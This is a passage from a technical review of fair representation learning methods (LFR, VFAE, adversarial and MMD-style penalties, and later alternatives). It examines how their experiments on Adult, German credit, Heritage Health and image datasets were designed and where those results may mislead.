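Zemel and colleagues used validation data to choose each method's settings, once for the lowest discrimination score and once for the highest Delta, which is accuracy minus discrimination. They then measured the chosen models on separate test data. LFR had the most settings to choose from, with 30 combinations of its constants, against five penalty weights for regularised logistic regression and four variants of fair naive Bayes. Trying more settings makes it easier to find a good compromise, so some of LFR's advantage may come from the larger search.

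LFR reached very low discrimination on all three datasets under both rules, with fairly high accuracy. Fair naive Bayes did well on Adult but much worse on Heritage Health. Regularised logistic regression limited discrimination more reliably, though it didn't match LFR overall. The paper shows these results only as bar charts scaled from 0 to 0.8, so differences of one or two percentage points are hard to see.

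Zemel and colleagues found LFR's success surprising because its parity term applies to the representation, while the rival penalty applies directly to predictions. It is less surprising given that the gap between the groups' average predictions is at most $L_z/2$. If $L_z$ is small on the test data, the discrimination score computed from predicted probabilities is also small.

LFR also had the best consistency on every dataset, meaning that its predictions for people with similar records were the most alike. Zemel and colleagues think the reconstruction term is the likely reason. The result may instead reflect how they chose which models to compare. They measured consistency on the models they had selected for least discrimination, and that rule favors predictions that hardly vary, which score well on both measures. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the methods' consistency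 at equal accuracy.

### What remained in LFR's representation

Zemel and colleagues tested the representation itself by training a linear probe to predict S from the K prototype probabilities. They compared it with a linear predictor that used all the original columns except S. On each dataset, the probe's score was much closer than the other predictor's to 0.5, which they took as the score of random guessing.

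The score is hard to interpret because it gives partial credit. A probe that outputs 0.3 for a man, where 0 means "man" and 1 means "woman", scores 0.7. Suppose the codes contain nothing about gender and 32.7% of the people are women, as in one version of Adult. A probe fitted by least squares would then output 0.327 for everyone and score about 0.56. A score near 0.5 is therefore compatible with complete removal, but it isn't comparable to the majority-class rate of 67.3%, which applies to yes-or-no guesses.

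The predictor trained on the original columns, which Zemel and colleagues call a simple upper bound, doesn't limit what a stronger classifier could learn from those columns or what the codes might contain. LFR's encoder uses separate feature weights for each group, so its codes can reveal gender even where the other columns don't. The probe on the codes was linear, so it was almost certain to fail once $L_z$ was small.

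Their other test measured parity directly. On the Adult test data, the largest difference between men's and women's average probabilities for any prototype was 0.0027, and the other datasets gave similar results. If the model had ten prototypes, $L_z$ was at most 0.027, and a vendor who received one prototype drawn for each person could not have reached a discrimination score above about 0.014. With 30 prototypes, the most that Zemel and colleagues tried, the maximum score would be about 0.04. This is strong evidence that a drawn prototype reveals little about gender. The test did not measure whether the encoder concentrates its probabilities on fewer prototypes for one gender than for the other, a difference that a vendor could see in the full vector.

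The gap is so small that the prototype probabilities probably varied much less from person to person than they would if the encoder had assigned each person almost entirely to one prototype. With ten equally common prototypes, such assignments would produce a largest gap above 0.0027 by chance about 99 times in 100, even if the distributions for men and women were identical and all 45,222 people were in the test set. The codes could still reveal a person's sex, because a flexible classifier can use small differences as well as large ones.

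### Reusing the representation for another task

A trusted party can't foresee every use of its encoding, so Zemel and colleagues also tested LFR on a task it had not been trained for. In the transfer experiment described earlier, they trained one linear predictor of age on codes that LFR had learned for predicting income on Adult, and another on the original records. Accuracy was less than 7% lower with the codes, and discrimination between men and women was more than 97% lower. If the predictor trained on the original records had a discrimination score of 0.20, the score with the codes would be below 0.006.

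The fall in discrimination follows largely from the parity term, because the age predictor was linear. The small loss of accuracy is more informative, since nothing in the training directly rewarded the encoder for keeping information about age. But the paper doesn't give the majority-class rate for age. If, for example, the direct predictor was right 75% of the time and always guessing the majority class was right 70% of the time, a predictor that lost five points would be no better than guessing.

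This was one new task on one dataset, and later results suggest that the finding may not generalise. Luo and colleagues took representations from several newer methods, first used to predict a patient's Charlson Index, a measure of illness, and reused them for a second task. With three of the methods, LMIFR, ICVAE and LAFTR, classifiers broke the chosen fairness limits more often on the second task than on the first. They conclude that classifiers for a new task can use sensitive information that those for the first task did not.

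### The 2015 comparison

Louizos and colleagues compared four encodings on the same three datasets and the same training and test splits: the original features, LFR, VFAE, and VFAE without its MMD penalty, which they call the VAE. They measured three things for each encoding:

- how accurately logistic regression and a random forest could recover S
- how much decisions differed between the groups
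- how accurately the model predicted Y

They considered hiding S and avoiding discrimination more important than accuracy on Y, as long as the representation did not become useless.

Louizos and colleagues wrote their own version of LFR, with 50 prototypes. Two of them, Swersky and Zemel, had also worked on the original, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the basic method. The larger number of prototypes matters because Zemel and colleagues had found that adding prototypes improved accuracy and worsened fairness. Louizos and colleagues don't report the weights they gave to LFR's three loss terms, so readers can't tell how strongly their version enforced parity.

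The discrimination and accuracy figures may also describe different classifiers. Accuracy comes from each model's own predictions, but according to the appendix, the discrimination scores come from the predictions of a logistic regression. This makes little difference for VFAE, whose built-in classifier is a logistic regression. It may matter more for LFR, whose built-in classifier is linear and whose parity guarantee doesn't extend to a logistic regression trained on the same codes.

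### Results on Adult

On Adult, LFR had both the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination. The paper shows this only in charts, but *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gives the accuracies as 0.823 for LFR and 0.813 for VFAE. Both are above the roughly 75% accuracy of always predicting an income below $50,000.

The random forest still recovered S from LFR's codes, which is the clearest early evidence that LFR can produce fair decisions without an invariant representation. A vendor who used the codes as intended would discriminate little, but could also infer the attribute with ordinary software if it wanted to. Louizos and colleagues concluded that VFAE removed the attribute best while keeping most of the information needed for prediction.

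The charts show each method at only one setting, so they don't establish which offers the better trade-off between accuracy and hiding the sensitive attribute. VFAE hid more of the sensitive attribute but predicted slightly less accurately. With a lower weight on its MMD penalty, it might have matched LFR in both accuracy and leakage. Settling the question would require varying the weights of both methods and comparing leakage at equal accuracy.

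VFAE's random codes may also have helped it in the probe test. If the probes were given random draws, as VFAE's own classifier was, the test compared noisy VFAE codes with exact LFR vectors. That fairly compares what each method would release, but it doesn't show how much the means of VFAE's codes reveal about the sensitive attribute.

### Results on German credit

On German credit, neither probe could recover S from any model's codes, yet LFR's decisions discriminated more than those of the VAE or VFAE. A representation invariant to S can't lead to unequal approval rates, so either LFR's codes contained information about S that the probes missed or the difference in approval rates was due to chance.

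Plain probe accuracy could easily have failed to show a leak. The chart of probe results for German credit starts at 0.78, which suggests that about four fifths of the customers belonged to one group. Suppose a bank refuses 20% of 160 people in the larger group and 30% of 40 people in the smaller one. The discrimination score is 0.10, so the decisions reveal something about group membership. But 32 of the 44 people refused are from the larger group, so "larger group" is still the best guess for everyone, and a probe given only the decisions can't beat the majority-class rate of 80%. Its balanced accuracy could reach 55%, compared with 50% for always guessing the same group.

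Chance is an equally plausible explanation, because the dataset has only 1,000 people. Even a perfectly fair classifier that approves 80% of both groups on average would get an average discrimination score of nearly 0.06 on test sets with 160 people in one group and 40 in the other. The chart of discrimination scores goes up only to 0.14. Xie and colleagues describe the data as having five different splits, but averaging over splits would not remove this error if they took the absolute difference within each split first, because absolute differences can't cancel.

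Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, show how unstable results on this dataset can be. They used age as the sensitive attribute and tested several fairness methods on 10,000 different divisions of the data for ten-fold cross-validation. They measured fairness as the difference in approval rates between age groups among people whose true label was positive. This difference varied considerably with the division, and more than accuracy did.

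Retraining a model on the same data can change its scores. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reports that neural networks' fairness scores vary much more between training runs than their overall performance does, mainly because of the random order of the training examples. VFAE trains on small random batches, so this problem can affect it too. Neither original paper reports how much its scores vary between runs, so small differences between the methods are uninformative on all three datasets.

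### Results on Heritage Health

Few of the patients in the Heritage Health dataset were admitted to hospital, so every model in the 2015 comparison seemed to predict that none of them would be. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the methods from their accuracies and discrimination scores on this dataset.

The logistic regression probe could not recover age from the codes of LFR or VFAE, but the random forest probe did better than chance on both. So in its own first tests, VFAE failed to completely remove the sensitive attribute from at least one dataset. A vendor could have used the codes to sort patients by age to some extent, although the models' own decisions treated everyone alike.

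### What the MMD penalty added

The VAE and VFAE differ only in the penalty, so comparing them isolates its effect. On Adult, the penalty considerably reduced the discrimination score, whether computed from decisions or from predicted probabilities. On German credit, discrimination also seemed to fall while accuracy stayed similar, subject to the noise described above. On Heritage Health, both probes could recover age from the VAE's codes, but only the random forest could recover it from the VFAE's. The model's structure alone clearly does not remove the attribute when S and Y are correlated.

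The penalty may have produced the Heritage Health result by removing the differences that a linear probe can use and leaving more complicated ones, or training may simply have shrunk the codes, which is the weakness of the penalty noted earlier. Many standard implementations of logistic regression discourage large weights and so perform poorly on very small inputs, while a random forest does not have this problem. Louizos and colleagues don't describe their probe in enough detail to rule out the second explanation. Standardising the codes before training the probe would rule it out.

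The Variational Fair Autoencoder also includes two-dimensional plots of the Adult codes, made with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar codes close together. Men and women were visibly separate in the original data and in the codes of a model that had neither S as an input nor the MMD penalty. With both additions, the groups became practically indistinguishable. (The caption refers to gender, although the text names age as the sensitive attribute.) The plots agree with the probe results but add little, because reducing 50 dimensions to two can hide differences that a classifier would find. The paper doesn't test the penalty without S as an input, so its results don't show how well the penalty would work alone.

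### Product reviews

Louizos and colleagues then tested attributes that are merely a nuisance. Removing such an attribute can raise accuracy because it need not discard anything useful. Their first test used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones in one category after seeing labels only from another, which gives 12 pairs of categories. The product category was S.

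"The Variational Fair Autoencoder" compares VFAE with a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which trains its encoder against a classifier that predicts the product category. VFAE was more accurate on nine of the 12 tasks and at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate on the other three. Its largest advantage was on the task from books to electronics, where its accuracy was 0.792 and DANN's was 0.733.

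Louizos and colleagues took DANN's results from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). That paper also reports how DANN and a plain network performed on features from mSDA, which learns to reconstruct reviews from versions with missing words and is not designed to hide the category. Averages over the 12 tasks allow VFAE's success to be compared with these results.

| Method | Average accuracy |
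|---|---|
| Plain network, original features | 0.761 |
| DANN, original features | 0.763 |
| VFAE, original features | 0.784 |
| Plain network, mSDA features | 0.803 |
| DANN, mSDA features | 0.813 |

DANN on the original features was a weak baseline, since it barely improved on a plain network. With mSDA features, DANN beat VFAE on 11 of the 12 tasks. The comparison by Louizos and colleagues is still reasonable because it gives both methods the same kind of input and they state which results they used. But it doesn't show that VFAE was the best method available for this task.

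The table also gives reason to doubt that hiding the category leads to better predictions. The category is easier to recognise from mSDA features than from the original features, yet a plain network trained on the mSDA features was more accurate on average than VFAE. Louizos and colleagues note that completely removing the category does not guarantee better predictions.

VFAE hid the category fairly well, but not completely. Random forest accuracy ranged from 0.533 to 0.562 and logistic regression accuracy from 0.562 to 0.599, where chance was 0.5. Logistic regression did better on all 12 tasks, the opposite of the pattern on Heritage Health, so an auditor can't assume that a more flexible probe, such as a random forest, will always find more. A linear classifier can combine thousands of weak clues from word counts, and VFAE's codes may have kept some of that structure.

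The paper doesn't report how the VAE performed on these reviews, so the contribution of the MMD penalty is unknown. The closest evidence is from *Learning unbiased features*, in which Li, Swersky and Zemel (2014) added an MMD penalty to an ordinary neural network. The penalty raised accuracy on all 12 tasks, by about three percentage points on average. However, they chose the settings that gave the best accuracy in the target category, which is impossible without labels for that category.

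### Photographs of faces

The last test used Extended Yale B, which contains photographs of 38 people under different lighting. The task was to identify the person, and S was the direction of the light, divided into five groups. Li and colleagues had designed the experiment a year earlier, training on one photograph of each person from each direction, 190 in all, and testing on the rest.

| Method | Lighting, random forest | Lighting, logistic regression | Identity |
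|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.952 | 0.961 | 0.78 |
| Neural network | not reported | not reported | 0.72 |
| Neural network with MMD, linear kernel | not reported | not reported | 0.78 |
| Neural network with MMD, Gaussian kernel | not reported | not reported | 0.82 |
| VFAE | 0.435 | 0.565 | 0.846 |

The three neural networks come from Li and colleagues. Their results fit the theory of the penalty well. A penalty with a linear kernel, which compares only means, raised accuracy by six percentage points over the network without a penalty, and one with a Gaussian kernel raised it by ten. VFAE was 2.6 points more accurate than the network with the Gaussian kernel.

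VFAE hid much of the information about lighting, but a good deal remained in the representation. Logistic regression still identified the lighting group correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing if the five groups were equal in size. Louizos and colleagues describe VFAE as effectively removing the lighting, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The gain in identity accuracy evidently didn't require complete removal.

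The small gap between VFAE and the earlier network is also uncertain. Neither experiment had a validation set, and Li and colleagues say they reported their best result on the test images to see how far each model could go. Louizos and colleagues set the weights on both classification and the MMD penalty to 200 for this dataset and don't explain how they chose them. The number of test images is unclear. Li and colleagues put it at around 2,000, while Xie and colleagues, who say they followed the same split, used 1,096. With 1,096 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so some or all of the 2.6-point difference could be due to chance.

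## How later methods scored against LFR and VFAE

Most later scores for LFR and VFAE come from papers that propose a competing method. These papers typically compare the new method with several older ones on Adult, German credit or a set of images, and report that the new one did best. Its designers also choose the settings for the older methods, so the size of its lead depends partly on how much effort they put into tuning each one.

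### Training against an adversary

LFR and VFAE measure the difference between groups with a fixed formula, $L_z$ or the MMD. Adversarial training replaces the formula with a neural network, the adversary, which learns to predict S from the codes. Edwards and Storkey, who published at about the same time as Louizos and colleagues, combine an adversary with an encoder, a decoder and a predictor of the task label. Their objective is

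$$\min_{\text{encoder, decoder, predictor}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; \alpha C + \beta D + \gamma E,$$

where $C$ is the reconstruction error, $E$ is the prediction loss, and

$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[s\log a(z) + (1-s)\log(1-a(z))\big].$$

Here $a(z)$ is the adversary's estimate of the probability that someone with code $z$ belongs to group 1. $D$ is zero when the adversary is certain and right about everyone. If the groups are equal in size and the codes reveal nothing about group membership, the adversary's best estimate is 0.5 for everyone, and $D$ is $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69. Training adjusts the adversary to raise $D$ and the encoder to lower it.

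Ideally the adversary would reach its best performance before each encoder update, but this would take far too long. Edwards and Storkey instead alternate, using one batch of data to update the adversary and the next to update the other three networks. If the adversary gets too far ahead, the encoder receives only a weak signal about how to improve, and if it falls behind, the signal is uninformative. They also tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%. This sometimes helped, but the training is not guaranteed to converge.

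Unlike the MMD, an adversary does not depend on a well-chosen kernel width, and it can look for any pattern that its network can represent. Edwards and Storkey did not settle when an adversary is preferable to the MMD. They did not test VFAE, but they compared their method with LFR in one of the more careful experiments of this kind. They used Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and Diabetes, which contains about 100,000 US hospital records. The task in Diabetes is to predict readmission, and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient is white.

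For each method they drew 100 random combinations of settings and trained a model with each. They then chose the model that did best on validation data by the score

$$\text{accuracy} - t \times \text{discrimination}.$$

Zemel and colleagues' Delta is the case $t = 1$. Edwards and Storkey let $t$ range from 0, where only accuracy matters, to 3, where a point of discrimination counts as much as three points of accuracy. They repeated the experiments on five random splits of the data. Their method had the better average test score at every value of $t$ on both datasets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero at most values of $t$ on Adult, and for $t$ up to about 2 on Diabetes. These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the five training sets shared most of their records.

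The design addresses two common weaknesses of such comparisons by giving both methods the same number of attempts and not relying on one arbitrary weighting of accuracy against fairness. But Edwards and Storkey measured only decisions and trained no probe on either method's finished codes, so the experiment can't show which method hid more of the sensitive attribute. Neither their experiment nor the later comparisons in this section measured consistency, so they don't test LFR's other aim, individual fairness. Lahoti and colleagues' small synthetic test, described earlier, provides more direct evidence on that.

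### LFR's sensitivity to its settings

Edwards and Storkey found that LFR depended heavily on its settings and starting values and often got stuck during training, though it gave good results after enough attempts. The softmax may be partly responsible. When the feature weights are large, nearly every person is assigned almost entirely to a single prototype, and small changes to the model hardly alter these assignments, so the gradients are small. The optimiser may also matter, since Zemel and colleagues used L-BFGS, while Edwards and Storkey say they used Adam, which works on small random batches, for all their models.

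If half of LFR's training runs get stuck and fail, 100 attempts still leave about 50 usable models. A researcher who tries only three settings has a one in eight chance of getting no usable model, and may then report a poor score for LFR without knowing that the training failed. A low LFR score is therefore weak evidence against the method when the paper doesn't describe its search over settings.

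Searching the same hyperparameter ranges for two methods can still favor one of them. Edwards and Storkey drew the fairness weight from 0 to 50 and the prediction weight from 0 to 10 for both LFR and their adversarial method. But LFR's fairness term is a sum of differences between averages, while the adversary's is a log loss, so a range that suits one may suit the other badly.

### An adversary without a decoder

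Xie and colleagues dropped the decoder and, as in VFAE, gave the encoder S as an input. Instead of alternating between networks during training, they put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient, so a single step can improve the adversary while updating the encoder to make the adversary's task harder. They tested their method against both LFR and VFAE.

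| Measure | LFR | VFAE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy on income | 0.823 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| German credit, accuracy on credit risk | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.744 |
| Extended Yale B, accuracy on identity | not tested | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Extended Yale B, probe accuracy on lighting | not tested | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The lead of two to three percentage points on Adult is too large to be sampling error, since even a test set of 5,000 people gives each accuracy a standard error of only about half a point. On German credit, chance could explain the lead, because even testing on all 1,000 customers would leave a standard error of about 1.4 points. A classifier that calls everyone a good risk is also right about 70% of the time on that dataset. On Heritage Health, every method was barely more accurate than always guessing "no".

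The lead on Adult is harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues report no discrimination scores, and their only probe for S is a logistic regression. It scored close to the majority-class rate for all three methods and could easily have failed to detect remaining information about S. A method that removes less of this information can be more accurate for that reason alone. The networks may also differ in how well they predict income, regardless of how they treat S. Removing the adversary would be the way to check, but Xie and colleagues report this test only for machine translation, where it lowered translation quality.

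They offer a different measure of fairness. For each value of the task label, they find the group that is rarer among people with that label, compute the model's accuracy on that group's members with the label, and average the results. For example, if few young people earn more than $50,000, young high earners are one such category, and a model that relies on age will tend to misclassify them. On Adult, the new method scored 0.788 by this measure, against 0.748 for a model without fairness constraints. On German credit, the scores were 0.676 and 0.648. The measure rewards a model for not relying on stereotypes, but it doesn't measure parity. A perfect classifier would score 1 even if it approved the groups at quite different rates.

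The face photographs give the most useful comparison with VFAE because both methods leaked equally, as measured by probe accuracy. The new method identified people four percentage points more accurately, a gap of about three standard errors with 1,096 test images. However, there was no validation set, and Xie and colleagues don't explain how they chose the weight on the adversary. If they compared several weights on the test images, some of the gap is due to luck.

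### Forgetting with a mask

The encoder in these methods has to keep information and discard it at the same time. Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting*, separate the two jobs. One network encodes a record into a code $z$, from which a decoder rebuilds the record, so $z$ should contain nearly everything. Another network computes a mask $m$, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the released code is

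$$\tilde z = z \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The adversary sees only $\tilde z$, and its gradient reaches the mask but not the encoder. An extra term pushes each entry of the mask towards 0 or 1, so that the mask either deletes a component of the code or passes it on.

Strictly speaking, only an entry of exactly 0 deletes information, because multiplying by any other fixed number can be undone. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that small entries also destroy information through rounding. This is doubtful because ordinary floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits at almost any scale, so dividing a component by 1,000 loses almost nothing.

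They tested VFAE but not LFR. Their probe was a two-layer neural network trained on the finished codes. Besides the datasets already described, they used pictures of 1,393 types of chair, where the encoder should hide which way the chair faces, and handwritten digits rotated by five angles, where it should hide the angle.

| Data | VFAE, task | VFAE, probe | Mask, task | Mask, probe | Floor for the probe |
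|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| German credit | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Extended Yale B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chairs | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rotated digits | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On Adult, the mask is nine points more accurate than VFAE in the table, with no more leakage. This gap probably reflects unsuitable settings more than a limit of the method, since Louizos and colleagues' own VFAE reached 0.813. About 75% of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a VFAE with an accuracy of 0.76 had learned hardly anything about income. The German credit result is more suspicious, because an accuracy of 0.70, with no variation over five runs, is what one gets by calling every customer a good risk. Encodings this poor may hide S because they contain little information of any kind.

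The results on images are more convincing, because VFAE did well on the tasks there and its codes still revealed the sensitive attribute. They also show that an adversary isn't always better than the MMD. On the chairs, VFAE had a task accuracy of 0.72, against 0.68 for Xie and colleagues' adversarial method, and a probe predicted the sensitive attribute from its codes with an accuracy of only 0.37, against 0.69 for theirs. On Adult, the same two-layer probe recovered the sensitive attribute from the codes of Xie and colleagues' method 89% of the time, though they had recovered almost nothing with logistic regression.

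Jaiswal and colleagues tuned three of their own method's weights over powers of ten but don't describe any tuning for VFAE. A larger search can make a method look better than an equally good one. Suppose two methods have the same mean accuracy, and the accuracy of each is normally distributed across settings with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 100 settings will on average be 2.5 points above the mean, and the best of five will be 1.2 points above it, so the method with the larger search will appear 1.3 points better. Many of the leads in these papers are about that size, although those on the image datasets are much larger.

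### Other ways to measure the distance between groups

Several researchers agreed with Louizos and colleagues that a formula is easier to train with than an adversary, but thought the MMD was the wrong formula. Akash, Lokhande and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Invariant Representations using Inverse Contrastive Loss*, object that it can be satisfied by a collapse. If all the codes move to a single point, the MMD is zero, and before they get there they may form tight clusters that make the groups easier to recognise. Their penalty treats pairs of people differently depending on whether they belong to the same group:

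$$\text{penalty} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\text{same group})\,e^{a - b\,d} + \mathbb{1}(\text{different groups})\,d^2\big],$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two codes and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The second part pulls members of different groups together, and the first pushes members of the same group apart, so the groups have to mix without shrinking to a point. When there are two groups of equal size, Akash and colleagues prove that the penalty equals a version of the squared MMD plus a term that discourages collapse. This addresses the same weakness as the shrinking codes of the two-layer VFAE.

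They didn't run VFAE or LFR, but they did run networks with two MMD penalties, which is the closest thing to a test of VFAE's penalty on its own. To choose settings, they considered the models whose validation accuracy was within 5% of an unpenalised model's and took the one that leaked the least information about the sensitive attribute. This rule holds accuracy roughly constant, which makes the rows of their table easier to compare. With gender hidden in Adult, every method predicted income with 83% or 84% accuracy.

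| Method | Probe accuracy on gender |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 84% |
| MMD penalties | 80% and 82% |
| Adversary without a decoder | 81% |
| Inverse contrastive loss | 75% |

The new penalty leaked least, but the probe still predicted gender with 75% accuracy, well above the majority-class rate of 67%, so none of the methods removed gender. The MMD penalties hardly helped, but they used different kernels from VFAE's Gaussian one, so VFAE's own penalty might have done better or worse. On German credit, with age as the sensitive attribute, all the probes scored between 75% and 78%, with standard deviations of two or three points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods.

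Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, compare distributions by their characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a set of codes is the average of $e^{i\,t\cdot z}$, which amounts to the average cosine and sine of a weighted sum of the code's components, with weights $t$. If two distributions have the same characteristic function for all $t$, they are identical. The penalty draws $k$ random weight vectors and compares each group with a standard normal distribution:

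$$\sum_{s}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big|\,e^{-\lVert t_j\rVert^2/2} - \hat\varphi_s(t_j)\Big|^2,$$

where $\hat\varphi_s$ is the characteristic function of group s in the current batch.

Sinigaglia and colleagues show in an appendix that this distance equals the MMD for a suitable kernel, and the random cosines that Louizos and colleagues used to speed up VFAE estimate the same kind of quantity. The main difference is that VFAE's penalty only compares the groups with each other, while this distance compares each group with a fixed target that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Shrinking the codes therefore no longer lowers the penalty. A simpler variant matches only the mean and variance of each component. Equal means, like LFR's parity term, guarantee protection only against a linear classifier.

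| Method | German credit, task | German credit, probe | Adult, task | Adult, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 69.0% | 70.0% | 75.2% | 67.5% |
| VFAE | 72.0% | 71.7% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| Adversary without a decoder | 69.5% | 81.1% | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| Characteristic functions | 74.6% | 69.0% | 85.0% | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance only | 74.2% | 69.0% | 85.0% | 67.9% |

On Adult, VFAE predicts income almost as well as the new methods but hides almost none of the sensitive attribute. Jaiswal and colleagues report a VFAE that hides the attribute completely but predicts almost nothing. Each table shows VFAE at a single setting, and a method with an adjustable penalty can produce either result depending on how the penalty is set. To compare VFAE with a new method, a reader needs to know how accurate VFAE is when it leaks equally little, and neither table shows this. Sinigaglia and colleagues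 do vary the settings in another comparison and plot the whole trade-off over ten runs, but they compare their method with the more recent Fair Normalizing Flows instead of VFAE.

The new methods' own probe scores also need care, because plain accuracy missed a leak on Adult that a better-chosen score could detect. The probe scores are within half a point of the majority-class rate, which suggests complete removal, but in a separate test on Adult, where guessing scores 50%, deep neural networks recovered gender about 57% of the time.

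Sinigaglia and colleagues also gain accuracy by giving up an aim of LFR and VFAE, which try to keep information for other tasks. They discard the decoder and keep only what predicts one task, arguing that retraining for another takes little compute, and they find that codes of one to three numbers work well. A table that scores only one task reflects any accuracy LFR and VFAE lose by keeping the extra information, but not its benefit for other tasks.

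### Attributes with many values

Xie and colleagues argue that any penalty that compares pairs of distributions becomes impractical as the number of categories grows. Fifty categories make 1,225 pairs, though VFAE's many-group formula, described earlier, needs only 50 comparisons. Continuous attributes such as age or income are harder, because almost everyone may have a different value. Xie and colleagues say an adversary could handle such attributes, but they tested only categorical ones.

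The usual workaround is to divide the attribute into bins, but a penalty that compares only two bins can miss information that the code still carries about the attribute. Suppose an encoder gives the code 1 to the youngest and third-youngest quarters of the population, and 0 to everyone else. Half of the people below the median age then have a 1, as do half of those above it, so a penalty that compares these two groups is zero. But anyone who sees a 1 knows that the person isn't in the second-youngest or oldest quarter.

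Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, replace bins with smoothing. To estimate the distribution of codes at age 40, they weight everyone by how close they are to 40, so a person of 41 counts almost fully and a person of 60 hardly at all. Their penalty is the average, over all ages, of the MMD between this estimate and the codes of the whole population. To score decisions, they use

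$$\Delta\text{GDP} = \mathbb{E}_S\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid S] - \mathbb{E}[\hat y]\,\big|,$$

the average gap between the mean prediction at a given age and the overall mean.

Kong and colleagues ran three two-group methods on Adult, after splitting age at the median. Beyond a certain point, strengthening these methods' penalties no longer reduced the gap. The researchers then tried an MMD penalty with more bins, comparing each bin with the whole population. Louizos and colleagues used the same formula for many groups, but in a variational autoencoder instead of a plain network. Adding bins stopped helping after ten on Adult and after three on a crime dataset, and the smoothed penalty still gave the better trade-off. In simulations with 100 data points, the error of the binned estimate grew as the number of bins rose from two to four. More bins leave fewer people in each, and small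 samples bias the MMD upwards.

This is reasonable evidence that VFAE's formula would work poorly with a continuous attribute, but it isn't a test of VFAE. Akash and colleagues didn't test VFAE either. They hid age in years in Adult by treating people of similar ages as members of the same group, then trained a network to predict age from the code. A larger mean squared error means less leakage. The error was 112 with no penalty, 129 with Xie and colleagues' adversary and 161 with Akash and colleagues' penalty, at similar accuracies on income. The corresponding typical errors are 10.6, 11.4 and 12.7 years. Ages in Adult have a standard deviation of about 13 years, so the last result is close to always guessing the average age.

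They also prove a lower limit on this error for any adversary whose output changes gradually with the code, but this limit is much lower than the measured error. With ages distributed roughly as in Adult, even a perfect score on their penalty would guarantee only that the typical error is at least about three years.

Newer methods also have trouble with attributes that have several categories. In *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*, Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025) reward a model for being accurate on average and about equally accurate in every group. They criticise methods such as VFAE because a model can satisfy a fairness penalty by predicting equally badly for everyone, but they don't test VFAE. They compare their method with three adversarial ones, including Edwards and Storkey's, which has replaced LFR as the older baseline.

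Their own results show the same failure. In one experiment, they used several racial categories in COMPAS, a set of US criminal-justice records, and predicted whether defendants would reoffend. As they raised the weight on equal accuracy, the gap in positive predictions between racial groups fell from 0.49 to 0.16, but the combined score for accuracy and consistency, which has a maximum of 1, also fell, from 0.21 to 0.02. Since the heavier weight favours consistency, the predictions had probably become little better than guesses.

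### LFR beside a foundation model

In August 2026, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* compared LFR with FairTFM, a tabular foundation model. Such a model is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables. Given some labelled rows from a new table, it predicts the labels of other rows without further training. FairTFM was trained on 300,000 synthetic tables. In each, a randomly chosen column served as the sensitive attribute, and a gradient reversal layer trained the network to hide it. A user can then mark any column as sensitive and use the network's internal codes as a fair representation.

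The experiment compares FairTFM's codes with the original columns, with LFR and with a correlation remover, which subtracts from each column whatever a linear formula can predict from S. The data are 2018 incomes in Alabama, with gender, race and age each used as the sensitive attribute in turn. Three classifiers used each encoding: logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The paper averages results over three random seeds and shows them only as plots. With XGBoost and gender, FairTFM's codes gave a better trade-off than LFR's throughout. The correlation remover made decisions less fair than the original columns did. It worked best with logistic regression.

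The remover's failure shows why a vendor's choice of classifier matters. The remover gives men and women the same average in every column, which is enough to stop a linear rule from separating them. But suppose it subtracts 2.3 from men's weekly hours and adds 2.1 to women's. Most people report a whole number of hours, so a 40-hour week becomes 37.7 for a man and 42.1 for a woman, and a decision tree can predict gender from the decimals alone. This may not be exactly what happened in Alabama, but LFR's full vectors of probabilities could have the same problem.

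The comparison with LFR is less informative. The paper varies one LFR setting over 19 values between 0.01 and 1, a narrower search than Zemel and colleagues' own. LFR gets stuck easily, so varying only one setting may have missed its better models. The paper also selects the best trade-offs on the test data, which gives a method with more models more chances of a lucky result. FairTFM contributes models from several stages of training for each of its four fairness weights. Finally, probes trained to predict the sensitive attribute reached an AUC of 0.54 on FairTFM's codes at the strongest setting, compared with 0.78 on the original columns, but the paper doesn't report the same test for LFR. Its plots therefore show how fairly three classifiers decide with each encoding, but not how much of the attribute LFR's codes still reveal.

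## What stronger classifiers recover from the representations

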